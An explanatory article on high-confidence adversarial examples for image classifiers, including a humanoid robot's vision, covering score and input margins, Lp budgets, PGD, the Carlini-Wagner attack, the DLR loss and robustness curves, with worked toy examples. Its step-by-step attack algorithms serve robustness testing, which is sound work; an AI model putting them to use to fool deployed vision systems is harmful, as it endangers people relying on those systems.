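# High-confidence adversarial examples as a robustness test for image classifiers and robot vision

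## Adversarial images, confidence and decision margins

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. A change to the pixels, often too faint for a person to notice, causes an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list) to report an ostrich in a picture that doesn't contain one. In a high-confidence adversarial example, the classifier ranks the wrong class far above the right one.

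Researchers use such images to test robustness, meaning how reliably a classifier gives correct answers when someone tampers with its input. Most of this work concerns software that only labels pictures. In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) applied the test to a humanoid robot, reasoning that a wrong answer can do more harm when the machine is in physical contact with people.

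### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour picture has three values for each pixel. Image files usually store these values on a scale from 0 to 255, and many testers divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer outputs one raw number for each class, called the class's score or logit. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

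Most networks then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cup scores of 4 for "cup", 2 for "bowl" and 1 for "vase". Softmax converts these scores to 84%, 11% and 4%, rounded to the nearest percent. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) notes that people treat softmax outputs as probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. But the formula doesn't guarantee that a classifier is right 84 times in 100 when it reports 84%.

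Here, confidence means how strongly a classifier favors its answer, measured by either its scores or its softmax probabilities. Scores are the more general measure because some classifiers produce them without a softmax step. These include support vector machines, an older method used in much of the early work, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from the training data.

### Score margin and input margin

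The score margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. In the example, the margin is 4 − 2 = 2 for "cup" and 2 − 4 = −2 for "bowl". A class has a positive margin exactly when the classifier predicts it. When the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of all images with such a tie.

The input margin, by contrast, is the size of the smallest change to the image, under a stated distance measure, that changes the predicted class. This is the distance from the image to the nearest point of the decision boundary. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) define both the logit margin, a gap between the network's outputs, and the input margin, a distance between input images. They call the input margin simply the "margin", so readers have to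 check which one an author means. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) lists "minimum distortion" and "robust radius" as synonyms for the input margin.

A classifier can become more confident without becoming more robust. Doubling every score the cup classifier produces gives the picture scores of 8, 4 and 2, which raises the score margin from 2 to 4 and the softmax probability of "cup" from 84% to 98%. But the order of the scores stays the same for every image, so the decision boundary does not move, and an attacker needs exactly the same change to the pixels as before.

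For a linear classifier with two classes, the straight-line distance from an image to the decision boundary is proportional to the difference between the two scores. If that difference is $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the image and $w$ is a list of weights, the distance is its absolute value divided by the length of $w$. Doubling the scores for every image doubles both the difference and the length of $w$, so the distance stays the same. A deep network has no such constant ratio, because the steepness of its scores varies from one image to another and along the path between them. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that a larger score margin need not go with a larger input margin.

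The score margin behaves like a distance only in the space of deep features, the numbers that a network's late layers use to describe the image. The final step from these features to the scores is linear. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* points out that the gap between the two highest scores is therefore proportional to the distance to the decision boundary in feature space, provided that the weight vectors of the classes are all equally far from one another. A large distance in feature space does not rule out a small attack, because an attacker changes pixels, and a small change in pixels may produce a large change in features.

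### How large is a change?

Four measures are commonly used to judge whether a change to an image is small, all from the family called Lp norms. L0 is the number of pixels that differ. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the differences. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L-infinity is the largest single difference.

In a four-pixel image with brightness measured from 0 to 1, one alteration might raise the second pixel by 0.3, lower the third by 0.4 and leave the other two unchanged. Another might change each pixel by 0.25.

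| Alteration | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels, by 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large in L2, but the first is smaller in L0 and L1, and the second is smaller in L-infinity. The kind of tampering tested therefore depends on the choice of distance. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) report that attacks under L2 or L-infinity slightly blur the whole picture, while attacks under L1 change a few pixels a lot and leave something like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these distances matches human perception perfectly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

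The perturbation budget is the largest change that the tester allows. A typical budget is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets every pixel value change by up to 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. To interpret a budget, readers need to know the distance measure and the pixel scale, and for L2 also the image size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 0.9 in a 28 by 28 greyscale image and about 7 in a 128 by 128 colour image. Some researchers avoid this dependence on image size by dividing the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the root, which gives a typical change per pixel instead of a total.

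Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. With a budget of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and an attack finds a successful change within the budget for 35 of those 90, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 55 images. A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound, but Carlini and Wagner observe that this is much harder in practice.

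### What the attacker wants and knows

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the classifier to choose a particular wrong class, such as a specific employee in a face-recognition system, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. Melis and colleagues call these attacks "error-specific" and "error-generic" respectively, because earlier security research already used "targeted" for attacks on a chosen user or sample.

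The results of targeted attacks depend heavily on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a wrong class drawn at random, the wrong class that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. A classifier can look much more robust with random or hardest targets than it would against an attacker who accepts any mistake.

A test also specifies what the attacker knows. In a white-box test the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects each score. Few real attackers know this much. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, explains in its taxonomy of attacks that testers assume full knowledge mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box test the attacker can at most send images to the model and read the replies, which may include the scores or only the predicted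 class. Gray-box settings lie in between; the attacker might know the type of network but not its weights. Even black-box attackers usually know something about the model. Biggio and Roli remark that anyone attacking a network for recognising animals knows that it takes pixels as input and that its makers trained it on pictures of animals.

That much knowledge is often enough because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made on one model frequently fools another. An attacker without access to the target can train a substitute, or surrogate, on similar data, attack it with full knowledge, and show the images to the target.

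### Two questions for a tester

A tester can use a minimum-distance attack to search for the smallest change that causes an error. This attack measures the input margin. Alternatively, the tester can limit the size of the change and use a maximum-confidence attack to find how confident an error an attacker can cause within that limit. This attack tries to give a wrong class the largest possible score margin.

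If an image lies 0.2 from the decision boundary and the attack has a budget of 0.5, a perfect minimum-distance attack stops at 0.2, where a wrong class barely outscores the right one. A maximum-confidence attack uses the rest of the budget to widen that lead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which compares more than a hundred implementations of such attacks, describes this as a trade-off built into the problem, in which higher confidence requires a larger change to the image.

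### Where the two questions came from

The two questions have separate histories, though neither began with deep networks. Researchers had tricked simple spam filters with well-chosen words by 2004. Today's methods go back to two groups who worked independently around 2013.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues came to the problem from computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, work dating from 2013) describes a spammer or malware author who wants to get past a filter. The filter is a two-class classifier with one score, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". A score just below zero is enough to get through, but the defender can then catch the attack by shifting the threshold slightly. A sensible attacker therefore pushes the score down as far as the limits on the change permit, so that the classifier's high confidence in the wrong label leaves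 room for such a shift.

One illustration of the idea used a handwritten 3 and a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. Each step of the attack changed the image by 10 grey levels in total, up to a limit of 5,000. The attack ran for 500 steps, continuing after the classifier first labelled the image a 7. The final image still only weakly resembled a 7, so a high score for "7" evidently does not require a close resemblance to one.

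The more serious trial used PDF files. The classifier counted keywords in each file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost every malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who had only a surrogate classifier trained on 100 files did nearly as well. The corpus was small (500 malicious files and 500 harmless ones), but a large one is hardly necessary to show an effect of that size.

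In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what deep networks learn, and had no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest L2 change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. By Biggio and Roli's account, they expected large alterations to the object or its background. Instead they found changes that the eye could barely detect, and they named the results "adversarial examples". The direction of a change affected accuracy far more than its size did. On handwritten digits, a typical adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel (on the 0 to 1 scale) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while random noise of strength 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left 51% of them correctly classified.

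The same paper gave early evidence that adversarial changes transfer better between networks when they are somewhat larger than the minimum needed to fool the first one. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on separate halves of the digit data, then showed the second network the adversarial examples made on the first. It got 5.9% of them wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they kept the direction of each change but increased its strength to 0.1, the error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for equally strong random noise. The networks were small and the task was easy, but the difference is clear.

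### Must an adversarial example be minimal?

Because the name came from the second group, many people also adopted that group's definition of an adversarial example as the *smallest* change that fools a model. Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about such attacks. In their view, minimal changes suit the original purpose of studying how sensitive a model is, but not security testing, because an attacker who is free to change an image by a certain amount has no reason to change it less. High-confidence examples also transfer better between models, and they had exposed weaknesses in several defences whose designers had tested only against minimal changes. Carlini and Wagner had already proposed using them in a transfer test that any new defence should have to pass.

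Biggio and Roli also argue, less convincingly, that a test with increasing budgets bounds the loss of accuracy at each level of change, whereas minimal examples give assurance only about an average level. This is a fair criticism of testers who publish only the average minimum distance. But a tester who keeps the distance for every image can count how many fall within any given budget, which is how Cinà and colleagues draw their accuracy curves. The bound also holds only if the attack found the adversarial changes that existed at each level.

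The complaint is also partly about credit. Biggio was the first author of the 2013 security paper, and the survey spends several pages showing that the field did not begin with deep networks. The point about definitions still holds. Carlini and Wagner require only that the altered image be close to the original by some distance measure, and NIST writes that an attacker can change the classification "often with only minimal perturbation". "Often" means that minimal perturbation is common but not required, so an image pushed well past the decision boundary still qualifies as an adversarial example.

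## Crafting images that are misclassified with high confidence

One way to craft a confident error is to limit how much the image can change and maximize the wrong class's lead over the other classes, as Melis and colleagues did for their robot. Another is to set the lead in advance and search for the smallest change that produces it, as Carlini and Wagner did. Both methods follow the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity rises or falls as each pixel value changes.

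A toy classifier is enough to work through both methods by hand. Its images have two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its three classes have the scores

$$A = 1 - x_1, \qquad B = x_1, \qquad C = x_2 - 1.$$

At the starting image, (0, 0), A scores 1, B scores 0 and C scores −1, so the classifier predicts A with a softmax probability of 0.665. Raising the first pixel lowers A's score and raises B's at the same rate, and the two tie at $x_1 = 0.5$. No decision boundary is nearer, so the input margin is 0.5.

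### Maximising the lead within a budget

Melis and colleagues build their attack on the score margin of a class $k$:

$$\Omega(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for the image $x$. In the untargeted form, $k$ is the true class and the attacker makes $\Omega$ as small as possible. When $\Omega$ is below zero, a wrong class has the highest score. In the targeted form, $k$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and the attacker makes $\Omega$ as large as possible. Biggio and Roli write the same attack with the sign of $\Omega$ reversed, so combining the formula from one paper with the update rule from the other will make the classifier more confident in the right answer.

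The attacker must keep the altered image within a distance $d_{\max}$ of the original, usually measured in L2, and keep every pixel between a lower and an upper bound. The bounds keep pixel values valid, for example between 0 and 255. They can also hold chosen pixels at their current values, which confines the change to a region such as a sticker.

The algorithm itself is short:

1. Start from the original image.
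2. Calculate the gradient of $\Omega$ with respect to the pixels.
3. Multiply the gradient by a step size $\eta$, then subtract the result from the image (untargeted) or add it (targeted).
4. If the new image breaks a limit, project it back, meaning move it to the nearest image that satisfies both limits.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a round changes $\Omega$ by no more than a small tolerance.

If the only constraint is an L2 budget, the attacker projects a change that is too large by shrinking it to the permitted length without changing its direction. If the only constraint is a set of pixel bounds, the attacker clips each value to its allowed range. Repeating gradient steps followed by projection is called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD produces confident errors because it doesn't stop searching at the decision boundary.

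In the toy example, take an untargeted attack with a budget of 1 and a step size of 0.1. B is the closest rival throughout, so $\Omega = 1 - 2x_1$ and its gradient is (−2, 0). Each step therefore adds 0.2 to the first pixel:

| Step | $x_1$ | $\Omega$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | A |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | B |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.6 | B |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1 | B |

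A sixth step would take the first pixel to 1.2, but the projection returns it to 1, so $\Omega$ stops changing and the search ends. B now leads A by 1 and has a softmax probability of 0.665, the same as A had at the start. A minimum-distance attack would have stopped with the first pixel at 0.5.

The only hard part of attacking a real system is computing the gradient. The iCub's vision system uses a deep network to turn the image into 4,096 features and a separate classifier to score them. Melis and colleagues use the chain rule to multiply the gradient of the scores with respect to the features by the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels. Standard deep-learning software calculates the gradient of the features automatically. The gradient of the scores exists for many classifiers but not for decision trees, whose output changes in jumps, so for trees they suggest attacking a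 smooth surrogate classifier instead.

### Fixing the lead and minimising the change

Carlini and Wagner start from a minimum-distance problem: find the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier predict a target class $t$. The condition "predicts $t$" is either true or false, so it gives a gradient search nothing to follow. They replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or negative when the target wins, and add this function to the distance with a weight $c$:

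$$\text{minimise} \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The difference inside the brackets is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, and the confidence parameter $\kappa$ keeps $f$ from falling below $-\kappa$. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, a bigger lead no longer lowers $f$, so the search can improve only by making a smaller change to the image. With $\kappa = 0$ the ideal result lies on the decision boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ moves it further into the target class's region.

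If the target in the toy example is B, the second pixel can stay at 0, because changing it would only add distance. The attacker then minimises $x_1^2 + c\,(1 - 2x_1)$, which is lowest at $x_1 = c$, unless the floor stops the search earlier, at $x_1 = (1+\kappa)/2$. With $\kappa = 0$ and $c = 0.3$, the search ends at 0.3 and the classifier still predicts A, because the distance term has too much weight. With $\kappa = 0$ and $c$ at least 0.5, the search reaches the boundary. With $\kappa = 1$, $c$ must be at least 1 to reach the floor, and the search then ends at (1, 0), the same image that PGD found with a budget of 1.

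PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack agree on the toy classifier because a change of length $d$ along the first pixel gives B a lead of $2d - 1$. PGD fixes $d$ and finds the resulting lead, while the Carlini-Wagner attack finds the $d$ needed for a chosen lead. On a deep network the two can disagree, because neither is guaranteed to find the best answer.

An attack can count as successful even when the wrong class leads by less than $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$ and $c = 0.7$, the toy search ends at 0.7, where B leads by only 0.4. Because $f$ is below zero there, the attack meets Carlini and Wagner's basic criterion for success. A tester who reports results "at $\kappa = 1$" should therefore measure each image's lead as well as check its label.

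### Choosing c, and keeping pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest $c$ that works. They find it by binary search, raising $c$ after a failure, lowering it after a success, and halving the remaining interval each time. If $c$ is too large, the early steps move quickly towards the target without keeping the distance small. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but with larger changes than necessary. The smallest working $c$ gave a change within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

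This takes a lot of computing. In their comparison of losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target, though they say 1,000 steps per value usually get close. In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) explain why finding the smallest change that fools a network is harder than finding one within a fixed distance limit. The images within the limit form a simple shape, such as a ball, that is easy to project back onto, while the images a network misclassifies form a complicated one. They called the Carlini-Wagner attack the most accurate of its kind at the time, but very slow.

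Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this with a change of variables:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh always returns a number between −1 and 1, so the search can change $w_i$ freely and the pixel stays valid. Clipping the pixels after every step would also keep them valid, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the objective instead can leave a pixel far beyond its limit, where the gradient is zero and does not move it back.

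The tanh step in Carlini and Wagner's attack seems to be a convenience, though many descriptions of the attack feature it prominently. In their tests with their best loss and the hardest targets, tanh and both kinds of clipping succeeded every time. The average change was 6.03 with tanh, 5.89 with clipping after each step, and 7.50 with clipping inside the objective.

The attacker also has to round each pixel value to a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo a change that barely crosses the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and count an attack as successful only after this step. A high-confidence example is more likely to survive rounding, but testers should still check the stored image, not the unrounded one.

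### Switching to another distance

Changing the distance measure in PGD mostly changes the projection step. For L-infinity, the attacker clips the change to each pixel at the budget and usually steps by the sign of the gradient, so each step moves every pixel by the same amount.

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes more work to adapt to L0 distance, which counts changed pixels and so has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the L2 attack, find the pixel whose change contributes least to the result, permanently restore its original value, and run the attack again on the remaining pixels. They repeat this until the attack fails. The procedure leaves a small set of changed pixels, though not necessarily the smallest possible.

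Penalising the L-infinity distance, which measures only the largest change to any pixel, makes the search alternate between pixels, shrinking the change to one while the change to another grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all changes fall below it. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, this attack could produce any chosen label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of one step in 255.

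### Scores or probabilities?

Carlini and Wagner chose the function $f$ above, which uses scores, by testing seven candidates on 1,000 cases. Some candidates used scores and others used softmax probabilities. The table below gives the results for MNIST with the tanh method. Each cell shows the average L2 change, with the success rate in brackets.

| Quantity that the attacker minimises | Random target | Hardest target |
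|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Highest other probability minus the target's, never below zero | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Smoothed version of the row above | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Amount by which the target's probability falls short of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability, with a negative sign | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
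| Highest other score minus the target's, never below zero | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Smoothed version of the row above | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the small changes in the second, third and fourth rows come from the easier cases. Among the losses that always succeeded, the plain score difference needed the smallest change.

Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst performer, which is odd because three other losses failed on most of the hard targets. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of the probability of a given class. It is also strange that it did so much worse than the loss in the fifth row, which is a logarithm of the same probability, and the printed formulas don't explain the gap. But the score difference outperformed the three failing losses by too much for that result to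 depend on these details.

They explain this by noting that the target's score rises roughly in proportion to the distance travelled along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. $c$ has to be enormous to move the image from the flat part, but once the curve steepens, the term that $c$ multiplies far outweighs the distance term. The average $c$ for the fourth loss in the table was about a million.

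PGD has no $c$, but its most common version also uses cross-entropy: the attacker raises the cross-entropy of the true class, which lowers that class's probability. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how this goes wrong when the scores are large. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

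where $y$ is the true class, the $z$ are scores and the $p$ are probabilities. If the classifier gives the true class a probability close to 1, every term is close to zero.

In the toy classifier, the cross-entropy gradient along the first pixel is about 0.58 at the starting image. Multiplying all three scores by 10 leaves every prediction the same but reduces the gradient to about 0.0009. Multiplying them by 1,000 makes the gradient so small that a computer rounds it to zero. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can work with a tiny gradient but not once it has been rounded to zero.

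Croce and Hein found this problem in a published model for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The model's cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, so PGD achieved little. Dividing the scores by a constant made the robustness measurement much more accurate. Rounding can also weaken attacks before the gradient vanishes completely. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) traces failed attacks to the relative error that rounding introduces into the gradient, and finds that this error depends directly on the gap between the two highest scores.

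Cross-entropy has another weakness, which perfect arithmetic would not fix. The true class loses probability when several rivals gain at once, even if none of them overtakes it. Suppose the true class scores 2 and an attacker can bring the two rivals either to 1.9 and 1.9 or to 2.1 and 0. The true class has a probability of 36% under the first option and 45% under the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first, where the classifier is still right, while one who maximises the lead of a wrong class chooses the second and gets an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a full example with a three-class linear classifier and a perturbation budget of 0.8. The change that maximises cross-entropy leaves the prediction correct, but a margin-based search finds another change of the same size that produces an error.

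For a high-confidence test, then, the score margin is the natural objective, since it is the very lead that the tester wants to measure.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

The margin is still sensitive to scale. Multiplying the toy scores by 10 also multiplies the margin and its gradient by 10, and an extreme factor could again cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between scores. The result is the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

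$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The attacker maximises the ratio, which is positive only when a wrong class has the highest score. In the toy example, the ratio is −0.5 at the starting image, 0 at the boundary and 0.5 at (1, 0). Multiplying all scores by 10, or adding the same number to each, does not change these values.

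The ratio needs at least three classes. Its targeted version replaces the numerator with the true class's score minus the target's, and replaces the third-highest score in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest. Without the change to the denominator, the numerator and denominator would be equal for any correctly classified image whose target class ranked third, so the ratio would be constant and its gradient zero.

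Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. Under the same automatic version of PGD, robust accuracy averaged 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the score margin and 48.5% with the DLR. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. But on individual models, the margin did up to 21% worse than the DLR, and never more than 5% better. For models trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

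Cross-entropy may still be useful at the very start of an attack. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) used it only in an initial phase, to calculate a first gradient, and then switched to the DLR. On a model for CIFAR-100 (100 classes), cross-entropy alone left a robust accuracy of 44.06%, the DLR alone 39.59%, and the combination 39.00%. The reverse order left 43.01%. The combination beat the DLR alone on every model they tried, though often by less than one percentage point.

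The DLR works well for finding errors, but it is a poor measure of confidence. Suppose the wrong class scores 1, the true class 0 and a third class −1. The ratio is 0.5. Raising the third score to −0.01 lifts the ratio to 0.99, although the wrong class still leads the true class by 1. A tester who searches with the DLR should measure this margin separately. To find the largest possible margin, the tester can run a second search on the margin itself, starting from the images that the DLR search found.

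### Step size and restarts

Algorithm 1 of the iCub paper uses a fixed step size $\eta$ that the tester must choose. The algorithm runs out of time if the steps are too short and jumps back and forth around the best point if they are too long. The right value also depends on the scale of the scores, because the algorithm multiplies the raw gradient by $\eta$. If the scores in the toy example were ten times larger, a step size of 0.1 would move the first pixel by 2 instead of 0.2. Using only the gradient's direction, or its sign, removes this dependence.

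Croce and Hein ran PGD with fixed step sizes for 1,000 steps and found that its progress usually levelled off early, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps improved the loss or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far. The tester chooses only the total number of steps. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six fixed-step versions on each of the 43 models. Auto-PGD was stronger on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the score margin and 35 with the DLR. This comparison is demanding because a tester would not normally know in advance which of the six was best. Auto-PGD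 was weaker mostly on models with misleading gradients, where very large fixed steps worked better.

Even with good steps, a gradient search can settle on a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. The standard remedy is to restart from several random points near the original image. Carlini and Wagner draw theirs from a ball around the image whose radius is the smallest successful change so far, since any result outside it would be a larger change than one already found. If the budget is fixed, the starting points should lie within it. One successful restart is enough when measuring robust accuracy, but a maximum-confidence test needs the restart that ended with the largest lead.

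### Any wrong class or a chosen one?

Class C in the toy example is an extreme case of a hard target. If pixel values can be any number, the nearest image that reaches C's region is (0.5, 1.5), at a distance of 1.58, about three times as far as the boundary with B. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, no image is classified as C. A test with C as its target would then find no adversarial examples, even though an untargeted attack fools the classifier with a change of just over 0.5.

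Untargeted attacks can go wrong too. At each step they push towards the wrong class with the highest score, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this class may not be the closest to the image. The score of the third-ranked class, for example, might rise much faster as the pixels change. The thorough approach is to run a targeted attack for every wrong class and keep the best result. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a substitute that needs less computation but is often less accurate.

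With many classes, testers compromise by trying only a few likely targets. Croce and Hein use nine in their ensemble of attacks. Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared such a targeted attack with their best untargeted attack. On the CIFAR-100 model, the targeted attack took 1,241 seconds and left a robust accuracy of 38.81%, while the untargeted attack took 215 seconds and left 38.94%. For counting errors, that difference hardly justifies nearly six times the computing time. Their experiments did not measure confidence, so it remains unclear whether the untargeted attack also comes close to the largest possible *lead*.

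### Why κ means nothing without the scale of the scores

Multiplying the toy classifier's scores by 10 leaves its boundary in place, just as doubling the cup classifier's scores did, but changes every measure of confidence:

| | Original scores | Scores times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's lead at distance 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B's softmax probability at distance 1 | 0.665 | 0.99995 |
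| Distance needed for $\kappa = 1$ | 1 | 0.55 |

Setting $\kappa = 1$ moves the image well into B's region with the original scores, but barely past the boundary with the larger scores. A tester who compared the two classifiers at $\kappa = 1$ would conclude that the second is much easier to fool with high confidence, although they differ only in the scale of their scores.

Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$ to as much as 40 to make digit images transfer between networks. One network in their study had scores roughly 80 times larger than another of the same design because of how they had trained it. A $\kappa$ value copied from one paper may therefore be far too high or far too low for another model.

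A simple precaution is to report $\kappa$ next to the classifier's typical score margin on unaltered images. In the toy example, that margin is 1 with the original scores and 10 with the larger ones, so $\kappa = 1$ equals the typical margin in the first case and is a tenth of it in the second. Comparing models at a fixed budget avoids part of the problem, though the size of the lead still depends on the scale of the scores.

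A recent medical study shows how differently $\kappa$ can behave on an unusual model. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that looks for small cylinders in CT scans of a plastic test object. The network rates its confidence that a cylinder is present from 0 to 3, imitating human observers who had rated the same kind of images. It also marks the cylinder's location.

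The network outputs a single number between 0 and 1 instead of a list of class scores, and the researchers divide that range into the four ratings. To run the Carlini-Wagner attack, they had to construct four artificial scores, or "pseudo-logits", from the number. They then raised $\kappa$ and recorded how often the attack changed the rating. The success rate stayed almost constant until $\kappa$ reached about 0.5 and then dropped sharply.

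Balli and colleagues attribute the flat part to the lead that the adversarial images already had. If the search ends with the wrong rating 0.5 ahead anyway, requiring a lead of 0.1 or 0.3 changes nothing. Beyond 0.5, the search could no longer reach the required lead and failed. This explanation fits the results, but it also suggests that the search was not finding minimal changes. With $\kappa$ near zero, a perfect search should end almost on the boundary, with hardly any lead, unless the artificial scores jump there. The network's output is also limited to the range from 0 to 1, so artificial scores constructed from it may not allow a large lead. The drop at 0.5 may therefore reflect how the researchers constructed the scores more than the network's resistance to confident errors.

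The remaining tests used $\kappa = 0.01$, so the reported success rates, 52% for the rating and 55% for the position, are for errors in which the wrong class needed only a tiny lead over the others. The 52% is also suspiciously low. The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no limit on the size of the change, and its inventors reached 100% on ordinary classifiers. A much cruder attack, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, changed the rating of up to 75% of the CT images while the alteration was still too faint to see, so the slower Carlini-Wagner attack must have missed some errors.

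## Measuring accuracy as the permitted change grows

Robust accuracy can change a great deal when the attacker's budget grows or shrinks slightly, so testers can plot it against the budget instead of relying on a single value. The resulting plot is a robustness curve, which some researchers call a security evaluation curve or a robustness-perturbation curve.

### Drawing and reading the curve

Suppose that models A and B label the same five images correctly, and that a perfect minimum-distance attack finds these smallest successful changes:

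| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images that need a larger change than the budget allows:

| Budget | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

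At a budget of 0.5, B's accuracy is 100% and A's is 40%. At 0.75, A's is still 40%, but B's has fallen to 0%. A tester who tried only one of these budgets would recommend the model that does worse at the other, without knowing it. The average smallest change, 0.60 for A and 0.64 for B, doesn't show this reversal either.

In symbols, if $d_i$ is the smallest successful change for image $i$ and there are $N$ images, the curve is

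$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\text{number of images with } d_i > \varepsilon}{N}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any tampering has $d_i = 0$.

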